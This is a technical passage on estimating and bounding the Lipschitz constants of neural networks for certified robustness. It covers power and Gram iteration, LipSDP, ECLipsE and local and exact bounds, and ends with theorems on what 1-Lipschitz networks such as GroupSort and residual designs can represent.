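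Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of W by ‖Wv‖ for a vector v of length 1, which is never above the true norm and is usually below it. This is a problem if the estimate is used in a proof. For example, a matrix that stretches one coordinate by 2 and the other by 1 has spectral norm 2. Starting from two equal coordinates, the successive estimates are 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997, but starting from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1. A random start makes the second case very unlikely, but convergence is still slow when the two largest singular values are close together. If the estimates for eight layers are each 1% too low, their product is almost 8% too low, and certification software that relies on it may issue a false certificate.

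Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm ‖W‖ from above. Replacing W by its Gram matrix WᵀW squares every singular value, so after t replacements the spectral norm is ‖W‖ raised to the power 2ᵗ. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. The 2ᵗ-th root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm is therefore an upper bound on ‖W‖. For the same small matrix, the bounds at t = 0, 1 and 2 are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001.

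The bound's maximum error is also easy to calculate. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the Frobenius norm is at most √1,000 times the spectral norm. After ten steps, taking the root reduces this factor to 1.0034, so the bound is at most 0.34% too high, whatever the entries are. Each step takes more computation than a step of power iteration, because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. Both methods need separate handling of rounding errors.

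### Pairs of layers

Even when the spectral norms are exact, the product bound assumes a worst case that rarely occurs. Each layer stretches one input direction most and maps it to a particular output direction. The bound is exact only if the ReLUs turn that output direction into the one the next layer stretches most. The two directions usually don't line up, and the ReLUs can only partly align them by switching neurons off.

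Scaman and Virmaux's second algorithm, SeqLip, estimates an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. It splits each weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation (the singular value decomposition), and shares the stretch of each inner weight matrix equally between the ReLU layers on either side. Each ReLU layer then has its own small matrix product. For each product, SeqLip searches for the neuron slopes between 0 and 1 that maximize the spectral norm, then multiplies the resulting norms together.

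For a network with one hidden layer, this bound is the steepest slope possible when each neuron can be on or off independently. The slope of the ramp is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of its neurons, so its largest possible size is 1, which is the true constant. For the identity network, the two minus signs cancel, so the slope is s₁ + s₂ and the bound remains 2.

If a layer has up to about 20 neurons, a computer can try every on/off pattern (about a million for 20 neurons). Larger layers need a greedy search, which Scaman and Virmaux found to be at most 1% off wherever they could check it against the exact optimum. However, the search can miss the worst pattern, which makes its result too low. For very large layers, they also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix. These approximations therefore give good estimates of an upper bound but do not prove one.

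Scaman and Virmaux also calculated how much SeqLip could tighten the bound under ideal conditions. If each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, every ReLU layer reduces the bound by a factor of about π. A network with five weight layers has four ReLU layers, so the bound would shrink by a factor of about π⁴, or roughly 100. Trained weights are not random, and their other singular values are not negligible, so the real improvement is smaller.

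### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, the method that most later work builds on. LipSDP uses the fact that if a ReLU neuron's input changes by v, its output changes by some p between 0 and v, so the product p·(v − p) is never negative.

Consider a network with one hidden layer, with weights W₀ before the ReLUs and W₁ after them. An input change d changes the inputs of the hidden neurons by v = W₀d, their outputs by p, and the network's output by W₁p. Suppose we can find numbers tᵢ ≥ 0, one for each neuron, such that

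L²·‖d‖² − ‖W₁p‖² ≥ 2 · Σ tᵢ·pᵢ·(vᵢ − pᵢ)

for every d and every p. For changes that real ReLUs can produce, the right side is never negative. Hence ‖W₁p‖ ≤ L·‖d‖, and L is a valid Lipschitz bound.

Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in d and p. It is never negative exactly when the matrix

```
[  L²·I        −W₀ᵀT      ]
[ −T·W₀     2T − W₁ᵀW₁    ]
```

has no negative eigenvalues, where T is the diagonal matrix of the tᵢ. LipSDP looks for the T that permits the smallest L. With the weights fixed, this is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, give the same condition for any number of layers and for other activation functions with bounded slopes. They insist on a diagonal T because later work found counterexamples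 to a version that allowed a fuller matrix.

The ramp can be done by hand. Both hidden neurons receive the input change d. Call their output changes p and q, so that the network's output changes by p − q. With t₁ = t₂ = 1 and L = 1, the condition holds because

d² − (p − q)² = 2p(d − p) + 2q(d − q) + (d − p − q)²,

which one can check by multiplying out. All three terms on the right are at least 0, so |p − q| is at most |d|. LipSDP gives 1, which is exact.

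LipSDP does worse on the identity network, whose neurons receive the changes d and −d. With d = 1, p = 1 and q = −1, both neurons satisfy the ReLU condition, since 1·(1 − 1) and −1·(−1 + 1) are both 0, and the output changes by p − q = 2. No choice of the tᵢ can therefore prove a bound below 2, so LipSDP does no better than the product bound. The real network can never change like this, because one neuron is on only for positive x and the other only for negative x. LipSDP allows both to be active at once because it applies the ReLU condition to each neuron separately. The same thing can happen in every copy of a chain, and for D copies LipSDP also gives 2^D.

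### What the weights leave out

LipSDP's matrix contains no biases, although biases determine when each neuron switches on. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 hidden neurons that all receive the input x with weight 1. Their output weights alternate between −1 and 1. If the biases run from 1 to 100 in order, the neurons switch on one at a time as x increases. Every second one cancels the slope added by the one before it, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. If the biases instead alternate between 1 and −1, all 50 neurons with a negative output weight switch on before any of the others, and the constant is 50. Because the two networks have identical weights, any valid method that uses only the weights must give both a bound of at least 50.

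LipSDP does handle another source of looseness, the rescaling of neurons. Because ReLU(10x) = 10·ReLU(x), multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Rescaling one neuron of the ramp this way raises the product bound from 2 to 10.1. LipSDP with a separate tᵢ for each neuron still gives a bound of 1, because the tᵢ can compensate for the rescaling.

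Kuang and colleagues therefore asked how much of LipSDP's advantage rescaling alone could provide. They searched for the rescaling that minimizes the product bound of a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer. The best rescaling they found reduced the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a faster relative of LipSDP, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling thus gave a little over half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. This result comes from one small network, but rescaling seems the obvious next step for anyone who already has a product bound.

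### Faster matrix methods

LipSDP is difficult to use on large networks because its matrix has a row and a column for every neuron. In the formulation of Abdeen and colleagues, the computation grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons multiplies it by eight. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network of 100 hidden layers by splitting it into sub-networks of six hidden layers each. By the composition rule, the product of the sub-networks' bounds is a bound for the whole network, but it misses any tightening that could come from analysing adjacent sub-networks together.

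Splitting the network completely, so that each layer has its own independent problem, gives a bound no tighter than the product bound. Abdeen and colleagues show that the best value for a single layer is then the square of its spectral norm. Multiplying these values and taking the square root gives the product bound.

*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) works through the layers in order, passing from each to the next a matrix that describes an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid contains all the changes that can reach that point for an input change of a given size. It can be longer in some directions than in others, whereas a single number, such as a spectral norm, would describe only a ball. The calculation for the next layer therefore doesn't have to allow for the largest change in every direction. ECLipsE solves only a small semidefinite program at each layer, and its variant ECLipsE-Fast replaces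 that program with an explicit formula.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives several alternatives to the ECLipsE-Fast formula, each with an adjustable constant. On three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, the new formulas gave tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast. These networks are tiny compared with modern image classifiers. An ellipsoid calculated without the biases still cannot be used to distinguish the two 100-neuron networks above.

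### Local bounds

A local bound can use the biases because many neurons are certain to stay on or off near a particular input. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this fact in a simple way in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*.

Huang and colleagues first calculate an interval for the input of every neuron, valid for all network inputs in the ball of radius ε around x. In the first layer, the input of a neuron with weights w can change by at most ‖w‖·ε. In later layers, they calculate the upper end of a neuron's interval from the previous layer's intervals, using their upper ends for positive weights and their lower ends for negative weights. If a neuron's whole interval lies at or below zero, the neuron outputs 0 throughout the ball and passes on no change. Huang and colleagues delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column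 from the matrix after it, then multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting a row or column never increases a spectral norm, so the result is never above the ordinary product bound.

For the identity network near x = 3, with ε = 1, the inputs range from 2 to 4. The neuron ReLU(−x) is off throughout this range, and deleting it leaves both weight lists with length 1, so the local bound is 1, which is exact. Near x = 0.5, the inputs range from −0.5 to 1.5 and either neuron may switch, so the bound is 2 again. For the ramp near x = 3, both neurons are always on, so neither can be deleted and the bound is 2, although the function is flat there and its local constant is 0.

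Multiplying norms discards the signs of the slopes, but here the slopes cancel, and a method that tracks them would get 1 − 1 = 0. RecurJac (2019), which bounds the network's Jacobian layer by layer, and the bound-propagation method of Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) are two such methods. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, and its largest spectral norm in a convex region, such as a ball, is the local Lipschitz constant there.

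When the ball is so small that no neuron switches inside it, the network is linear there and has a single Jacobian, whose spectral norm is the local constant. Xu and Sivaranjani (2026), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, report that their local bounds approach this exact value as the region shrinks. The bounds are least accurate over large regions, which certificates with a large radius require. Because the calculation treats neurons as if they varied independently, the intervals widen from layer to layer until almost every neuron might switch and the local bound is hardly better than a global one.

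Huang and colleagues use power iteration on the reduced matrices to limit the computation needed for a separate bound for every input. This makes training fast, but power iteration approaches a norm from below, so a final certificate requires checking that the iteration has converged.

### Exact search

An exact method must determine which on/off patterns occur. In the identity network, only two of the four patterns occur (apart from the single point x = 0), and the slope is 1 in both. The pattern with slope 2, in which both neurons are on, never occurs. In the ramp, three patterns occur, with slopes 0, 1 and 0. The exact constant is therefore 1 for both networks.

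Larger networks have too many patterns to list, so solvers try to rule out most of them in groups. In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes/no variable for whether each neuron is on. Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan published LipBaB in 2021. It uses branch and bound, which splits a region into parts, calculates an upper bound on the slope in each part, and discards any part whose bound is below a slope already found elsewhere. It then splits the remaining parts again.

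All known exact methods can take exponential time, and Huang and colleagues describe them as typically practical only for small networks that have already been trained. Branch and bound can be stopped early and still give a valid upper bound, which is the largest of the upper bounds on the remaining parts.

### Sampled gradients and CLEVER

A network's slope at any input is at most its Lipschitz constant, so the largest slope measured over many inputs gives only a lower bound on the constant. This is not enough for a certificate, which requires a proven upper bound.

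The largest slope found by sampling can be far below the true Lipschitz constant, even for a function with one input. The function 100·ReLU(x) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.001) has a slope of 100 on an interval of length 0.001 and is flat everywhere else. If we measure its slope at 1,000 random points between 0 and 1, there is a 37% chance that every measurement is 0. With many inputs, random points cover even less of the space. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, halving the width of a cube divides its volume by 2⁷⁸⁴.

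CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, tries to correct for the points that sampling misses. It draws batches of random points around an input, records the largest gradient in each batch, and fits a distribution from extreme value theory to these maxima. It then uses the upper end of the fitted distribution as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The estimate may be above or below the true constant, and we can't tell which from the calculation. In the example above, if all the measured slopes are 0, no fitted curve can recover the 100. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) compares several methods on trained classifiers and remarks that CLEVER's values for high-dimensional networks have proved quite loose, which left the correct constants of those classifiers uncertain.

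Lower bounds are still useful because they limit how loose an upper bound can be. Searching for places where the function is steep gives much tighter lower bounds than random sampling. Kuang and colleagues start with two training images x and y and adjust both to maximize ‖f(x) − f(y)‖/‖x − y‖. They repeat this twenty times and keep the largest result.

### How loose are the bounds in practice?

Kuang and colleagues cite reports in which the product bound is too high by factors ranging from about 100 to more than 10²⁰. For one CIFAR-10 network in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), the product bound was 727 and the largest constant measured on the data was 19.28. The product bound is therefore at most 38 times too high, and the true factor may be smaller, since the network could be steeper away from the data. For an MNIST network in the same study, the product bound was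 998 and a tighter method gave 407. Tighter bounds are usually hardest to compute for the networks where they would be most useful, and this method needed too many resources to run on the CIFAR-10 network.

Kuang and colleagues object that many papers call a bound tight if it is well below the product bound, which doesn't show how close it is to the true Lipschitz constant. For example, a bound of 407 is 2.5 times lower than a product bound of 998 but could still be 20 times too high. They instead divide the upper bound by a lower bound, which gives a guaranteed limit on how many times too high the upper bound can be.

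They applied this test to MNIST networks that they trained in two ways:

| Training | Product bound | Lower bound found by search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 187.32 | 58.99 | 3.18 |
| With a penalty on the product bound | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 |

For the penalized networks, the bound that takes the least computation is thus at most about 10% above the true Lipschitz constant. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the penalized network's upper and lower bounds were both 5.84. On MNIST, the penalized networks had a test error of 1.41%, compared with 1.70% for ordinary training.

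### Training for a tight bound

A better bounding method can only bring the bound closer to a network's true Lipschitz constant, while training with the penalty can reduce the constant itself. The ordinary MNIST networks have a true constant of at least 59, so no bounding method could have gone below that. With the penalty, the true constant is at most 5.69, at least ten times smaller.

Training can also make the bound more accurate, because different sets of weights can give the same function but different bounds. For x between −10 and 10, the identity network has the same outputs as ReLU(x + 10) − 10. The second form has one neuron with both weights equal to 1, so its product bound is 1. A bounding method is applied to fixed weights, but training can change the weights from the first form to the second.

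The product bound, which multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, depends on how a function is split into layers. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, yet the product bound is 100. Two layers that each leave the input unchanged compute the same function with a product bound of 1. Kuang and colleagues proved that when linear layers together leave the input unchanged, the product bound is 1 exactly when every layer is a rotation or reflection, apart from an overall scale. Such a layer stretches all directions equally, so the bound is exact whichever direction the next layer stretches most.

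A penalty on the product bound pushes a network towards this state. It acts only on the largest singular value of each matrix, so training can raise the smaller ones to that level without increasing the penalty. In the penalized MNIST networks, the singular values clustered near the largest one. Those networks also used cosines and sines in place of ReLUs. The pair (cos x, sin x) always moves at speed 1 as x changes, so a small change in x always changes the output, whereas a switched-off ReLU stays at zero. In further experiments, however, Kuang and colleagues attributed most of the tightness in deeper networks to the penalty rather than to the activation function.

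Huang and colleagues also train the network to make the bound tight, but they use their local bound. They give each ReLU a learned upper limit, so that a neuron's output can be constant at that limit as well as at zero. They also add a loss term that encourages neurons' outputs to stay constant throughout the ball. As a result, they could delete more than 45% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices.

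Huang and colleagues think training against a global product bound is a mistake. A loose bound forces the network to be flatter than the certificate requires, and they blame this for the lower accuracy of earlier certified networks. Kuang and colleagues reply that training can tighten the bound by changing the network's weights. Their results support this for small networks on MNIST, an easy dataset. For it to work as well on harder tasks, training must be able to find weights that give both a tight bound and good accuracy.

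LipSDP is much harder to use in training. Its condition multiplies the weights by T, so it is convex when the weights are fixed but not when both can change. Abdeen and colleagues restore convexity with a change of variables, but they must still keep the new variables consistent with the network's weights, and they cannot guarantee that the whole procedure finds the best solution.

A penalty on the constant usually reduces the margins as well, so the tenfold reduction in the constant does not imply a tenfold increase in certified radii. The attack results are a better guide to the practical gain. When Kuang and colleagues attacked the test images with changes of up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, the error rate was 13.04% for the ordinary networks and 4.90% for the penalized ones.

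### The effect on comparisons with the task

The robustness ratio divides the task's Lipschitz constant by the model's, so overestimating the model's constant makes the ratio too low by the same factor. Suppose a numerical task has a constant of 4 and a model of it has a true constant of 2. The ratio is 2, so the model must make errors where the task is steepest. If the only available bound on the model's constant is 10, five times too high, the calculated ratio is 0.4. Someone who trusted this number would conclude that the model was too sensitive and try to flatten it further, which would increase the errors it is forced to make.

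For labels, a bound that is five times too high makes the certified radius five times smaller. A classifier that could have certified half the task radius at some input would certify only a tenth of it. The classifier might already be as robust as the task allows for an equal guarantee, but its certified radius would make it look much less robust.

The factor by which a bound exceeds the true Lipschitz constant differs between networks, so bounds are unreliable even for comparing models. A network with a tight bound can look more robust than one whose true constant is smaller. The product bounds for Kuang's penalized MNIST networks are 33 times smaller than those for the ordinary ones, but given the lower bounds as well, the true constants could be anywhere from 10 to 36 times smaller.

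It is therefore better to report the robustness ratio as a range. If a search has found a slope of L_low and a proof gives the upper bound L_high, the ratio for a numerical task with constant L* lies between L*/L_high and L*/L_low. Suppose L* is 100. A model whose constant lies between 59 and 187 has a ratio between about 0.5 and 1.7, so it could be more or less robust than its task. A model whose constant lies between 5.18 and 5.69 has a ratio between about 17.6 and 19.3, so it is certainly too flat to follow the task closely.

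## Theorems on what bounded networks can represent

A model with a robustness ratio of 1 has the same Lipschitz constant as its task, L*. Such a model can match the target function exactly, because the target has that constant too. But a network can represent only some functions, and a certificate also needs a bound computable from the network's weights. The activation function, the connections between layers and the choice of distance determine whether networks with a provable constant of L* can match every target function with that constant.

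### From examples to a function

Suppose we know the correct answers y₁, …, yₙ at the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and no two answers differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. In 1934, Edward McShane proved that some L-Lipschitz function on the whole space then gives all of these answers. One such function is

F(x) = the smallest value of yᵢ + L·‖x − xᵢ‖ over all examples i.

Each term is a cone with slope L, and the smallest of several L-Lipschitz functions is also L-Lipschitz. At an example xⱼ, the term for xⱼ equals yⱼ, and the condition on the answers keeps every other term at or above yⱼ.

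The examples rarely determine the function. If the answer is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, a 1-Lipschitz function that fits both examples can take any value from 0 to 1 at x = 1.

When each answer is a list of m numbers, applying McShane's formula to each number separately only guarantees a Euclidean constant of √m·L. Mojżesz Kirszbraun proved, also in 1934, that an extension with constant L exists if both inputs and outputs use Euclidean distance. With other distances, such an extension may not exist. For example, the inputs (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are all 2 apart in ℓ∞. If their outputs are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 2 in the Euclidean plane, the function has constant 1 on these inputs. The input (0, 0) is at distance 1 from all three, so an extension with constant 1 would have to send it to a point within 1 of every corner. No such point exists, since even the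 centre of the triangle is 1.155 from each corner.

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) constructs an explicit function for data with labels 1 and −1 in which examples of different classes are always more than c apart. The function has a cone of height 1 or −1, matching the label, and radius c/2 around each example, and is 0 elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 2/c, and it has the right sign everywhere within c/2 of every example, the same radius as the distance-difference classifier.

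### Boundaries and margins

Bounding a classifier's Lipschitz constant does not restrict which answers it can give. Dividing the weights and biases of a trained ReLU network's last layer by the network's product bound gives a new network that has a product bound of 1 and the same answer to every input. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue on this basis that 1-Lipschitz networks can realise any decision boundary and are as accurate in principle as unconstrained ones. If a trained 1-Lipschitz network is less accurate, something else must be the cause. They point to the settings of the training loss, which determine how much accuracy the network gives up for larger margins.

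Dividing a network's output by its Lipschitz bound shrinks the margins by the same factor as the bound, so the certified radii don't change. Large radii also require a steep score. The ideal score for two classes is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues point out that its slope is exactly 1 almost everywhere, and that its absolute value at an input is the largest radius that can be certified there. It is harder to build networks that reach this slope and still have a provable Lipschitz constant of 1.

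### How ReLU networks lose slope

The function |x| has slope −1 or 1 everywhere except at 0. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has a product bound of 2. The identity network also had a bound of 2, but other weights reduced it to 1 on a bounded interval. Huster and colleagues proved that no choice of weights reduces the bound to 1 for |x| when changes are measured in ℓ∞, where a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix.

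The proof measures how much a function's slope varies along a line by adding the sizes of all the changes in slope to the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends. This total is 2 for a straight line of slope 1. Applying a ReLU never increases the total, and a weighted sum of functions has a total no larger than the sum of their totals weighted by the absolute values of the weights. A network with a product bound of k therefore has a total of at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes by 2 and its two end slopes add another 2, so its total is 4 and a network that represents it must have k of at least 2.

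The same argument gives a lower bound on the error of a network with a product bound of 1. Suppose the network approximates |x| to within e for x between −1 and 1. Its output must fall by at least 1 − 2e on the left half and rise by at least as much on the right, so its total is at least 4(1 − 2e). This cannot exceed 2, so e is at least 1/4. The function 1/4 + |x|/2, which is half as steep as |x|, achieves this error with a product bound of 1. An error of 1/4 is also the least that a robustness ratio of 2 would permit on this task.

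A zigzag with n corners and slopes of 1 and −1 needs a product bound of at least n + 1, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. No finite product bound is enough for the sine function on the whole line.

This is partly due to the loose bound. For the two-neuron network that computes |x|, LipSDP gives the exact Lipschitz constant of 1 because it analyses both layers together. Huster and colleagues found that another method of this kind, which maximises over all on/off patterns, is also exact for |x| but becomes arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate.

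They claimed that their limit carries over to ℓ2 because a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This is wrong in general, since a column of two ones has a spectral norm of 1.41 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, gave a separate argument for ℓ2. The slope of a ReLU network at any input is a product of its weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix between each pair that has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, no factor can lengthen a vector, so the network has slope 1 only if no factor shortens the vector either. A neuron that is off shortens it unless that neuron has no effect on the output. If the slope is 1 at every input, every neuron that affects the output must therefore always be on, which makes the network linear.

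The theorem covers all activation functions that act on one number at a time, never decrease and are 1-Lipschitz. It concerns slopes of exactly 1, but the conflict between steep slopes and nonlinearity also appeared in practice. When a ReLU network was trained on MNIST with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, its steepest slopes on the data were closer to 8. Smaller limits on the constant forced neurons to be on more often, and in the worst case about 10% of them were always on and so acted linearly.

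### Sorting instead of switching off

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. Because sorting only rearranges numbers, it never shrinks the gradient. GroupSort with groups of two is called MaxMin, and it maps a pair (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)). A MaxMin network can compute |x| as the larger of x and −x, with a product bound of 1.

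To show that such networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, they proved a restricted version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation. Consider a set of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded region, and suppose that

- whenever the set contains two functions, it also contains their pointwise maximum and minimum
- for any two inputs x and y, and any values a and b that differ by at most the distance between them, some function in the set has the value a at x and b at y.

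Then the set contains functions arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function on the region.

The proof resembles McShane's formula. Let f be the target and fix an input x. For every other input y, choose a function from the set that agrees with f at x and y. By continuity, this function stays below f + ε in a neighbourhood of y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region, so the minimum of the corresponding functions is below f + ε everywhere. It still equals f at x, so it is above f − ε near x. The maximum of these minima over finitely many choices of x is within ε of f everywhere. Every step preserves the constraint because maxima and minima of 1-Lipschitz functions are 1-Lipschitz.

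GroupSort networks meet the first condition because one can run two networks side by side and sort their outputs. A linear function meets the second. In the construction for ℓ2 inputs, each row of the first matrix has length at most 1, and the absolute weights in each row of every later matrix sum to at most 1. Every number the network computes, including the output, is then a 1-Lipschitz function of the input.

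Networks for ℓ2 certificates usually limit the spectral norm of every weight matrix to at most 1 instead. The proof fails for them because stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1, so that both receive the same input, can produce a matrix of spectral norm √2. Anil and colleagues left this case open, although in their experiments they found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks could not approximate.

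### ReLU with a skip connection

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that ReLU can also work if each layer corrects its input instead of replacing it. Their layers, which Meunier and colleagues had already used for robust classifiers, have the form

x − τ·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖².

When the input changes by d, the ReLU outputs change by S·W·d, where S is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The layer's output therefore changes by (I − τ·WᵀSW)·d. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of I − τ·WᵀSW lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

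With a single input, W = 1 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is −|x|. AutoLip's rule for skip connections would give this layer a bound of 3, because it ignores cancellation between the two parts. With two inputs, W = (−1, 1)/√2 and τ = 2, the layer returns the larger and the smaller input, as MaxMin does. The theorem about monotone activations does not apply here because it assumes a plain chain of layers.

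Murari and colleagues proved two approximation theorems for functions with one output on a closed and bounded region. In the first, networks of unlimited width and depth can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, with no limit on the norm of the initial matrix, which feeds the input into the residual layers. The theorem considers only networks that are 1-Lipschitz overall, which the layers alone do not guarantee. Brau and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the residual term is sufficient for expressivity. The result does not yet justify the usual practice of also limiting the initial matrix to norm 1, a case that Murari and colleagues state their theory does not cover.

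The second theorem removes this gap by adding constrained linear maps between the residual layers. Explicit constraints guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a width of d + 3 is enough for d inputs. The proof writes any continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces as a maximum of minima of linear functions. The network keeps a copy of the input in d coordinates and uses the other three for the current linear function, a running minimum and a running maximum. It processes the linear functions one at a time, so a function with more pieces needs more layers but no extra width.

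Brau and colleagues describe the general ℓ2 case as open for functions with several outputs. Murari and colleagues show that networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but these networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. The difficulty is that m outputs, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1, can have a joint constant of up to √m. In ℓ∞ the joint constant remains 1, and Anil and colleagues extended their result to several outputs in that norm.

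The gap matters less for classification than for tasks such as image restoration, where the output is a long list of numbers. A classifier can compute each class's score with a separate network that approximates the negative of the distance to the nearest input of that class. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the certified radius is about half the distance to the nearest other class, as with the distance-difference classifier.

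### Many small changes at once

Limits that depend on the input dimension appear when changes are measured in ℓ∞. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies what standard Lipschitz networks can do with inputs made only of zeros and ones. In these networks, the absolute weights in each row add up to at most 1 and the activation is any 1-Lipschitz function of one number. Any two different zero-one inputs are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a nearest-neighbour classifier certifies a radius of 1/2 on all of them.

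The logical OR of d pixels is 0 if all are off and 1 otherwise. A neuron has a total weight of at most 1 to divide among the pixels, so if it reacts strongly to one, it has little weight left for the others. Zhang and colleagues proved that this limit holds for any number of layers. Switching on each pixel alone in a blank image produces d changes in any given output, and these changes add up to at most 1.

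A two-class network has two scores, so the d changes in their difference add up to at most 2, and at least one of them is no larger than 2/d. To classify both images correctly with margin M, the difference must change by 2M. Hence M is at most 1/d, and the certified ℓ∞ radius, which is half the margin, is at most

1/(2d).

With 784 pixels, this limit is about 0.0006, a sixth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, although 0.5 is possible. Zhang and colleagues proved the same limit for suitable datasets based on any non-constant function that depends only on how many pixels are on, such as AND, majority and parity.

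The result also holds for numerical outputs. When a standard network approximates the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1, its error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) on some input. For large d, this is hardly better than always answering 1/2.

These limits apply even with |x| as the activation, which preserves slopes. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that losing slope is not the whole explanation, at least for ℓ∞. The maximum of x and y, which equals ((x + y) + |x − y|)/2, illustrates the difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A rotation can produce (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, and a final row with two weights of 1/√2 combines the first with the absolute value of the second. The product bound for this calculation is 1 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞.

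Sorting again avoids the limit, but the depth needed depends on the size of the groups being sorted. MaxMin compares only two numbers at a time, so a MaxMin network needs more than ten layers to approximate the largest of 784 numbers accurately, while earlier work had used at most four. For some functions of zeros and ones, it needs a depth proportional to d. An ℓ∞-distance network, whose neurons compute ‖x − w‖∞ + b, can represent any function of zeros and ones in two layers. If every entry of w is a large negative number −c and b is also −c, the neuron returns the largest input. Zhang and colleagues combined weighted sums with full sorting in SortNet, which reached a certified accuracy of 93.4% on MNIST for pixel changes of up to 0.3.

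### Rounding the corners

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, assumes that the Lipschitz constant is known exactly and finds a different limit. He first proves that Lipschitz certification is complete if any Lipschitz function is allowed, meaning that for every decision boundary, some function has that boundary and certifies exactly the inputs at least ε from it. This strengthens the earlier result of Leino and colleagues on global constants, which covered only finitely many inputs.

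Completeness fails for networks with ReLU or MaxMin because they are piecewise linear. The inputs at distance ε from a corner form a curve, which the straight segments where a piecewise linear score equals ε cannot match. For example, the score max(x₁, x₂) has a boundary with a right-angled corner at the origin. At the point (1, 1), the score certifies a radius of 1, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, 1.41 away. With d inputs, the corresponding score still certifies a radius of 1 at (1, …, 1), but the correct radius is √d, which is 28 for 784 inputs.

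Leino also calculated how common such points are. In the cube of width ε just outside the corner, this score certifies nothing at radius ε. With two inputs, 79% of the cube is within ε of the corner, so the score wrongly rejects the other 21%. With ten inputs, the wrongly rejected share rises to 99.8%.

Extra pieces can round off the corner. In Leino's two-dimensional experiment, a MaxMin network with two hidden neurons could represent the ideal boundary, but a trained network with 20 still failed to certify some of the data. One with 200 certified nearly all of it. Networks that were too small tended to flatten the corner, so the limitation may lower accuracy instead of leaving correct answers uncertified.

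Much of this cost comes from training. The score

the largest of cos(θ)·x₁ + sin(θ)·x₂ for θ = 0°, 15°, 30°, …, 90°

has only seven pieces. It has a constant of 1 and the same boundary as max(x₁, x₂), and it certifies at least 99% of the true distance everywhere. Nor does the number of pieces have to explode with the dimension for this kind of corner. One can apply the seven-piece score to pairs of inputs, then to pairs of the results, and so on. For 784 inputs this takes ten levels and 783 copies, and it certifies at least 91% of the true distance. A network that is not deep enough to combine results in this way may need far more pieces, and irregular boundaries may have no such shortcut.

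### Size, training and unseen inputs

Some tasks require enormous networks to classify robustly. Suppose there is one input at each of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube, and the inputs are divided between two classes in any way. Each input then gets one more coordinate, 0.01 for the first class and −0.01 for the second. Different inputs are still at least 1 apart in ℓ∞. A classifier that looks only at the sign of the new coordinate is always right, but its robustness radius is only 0.01.

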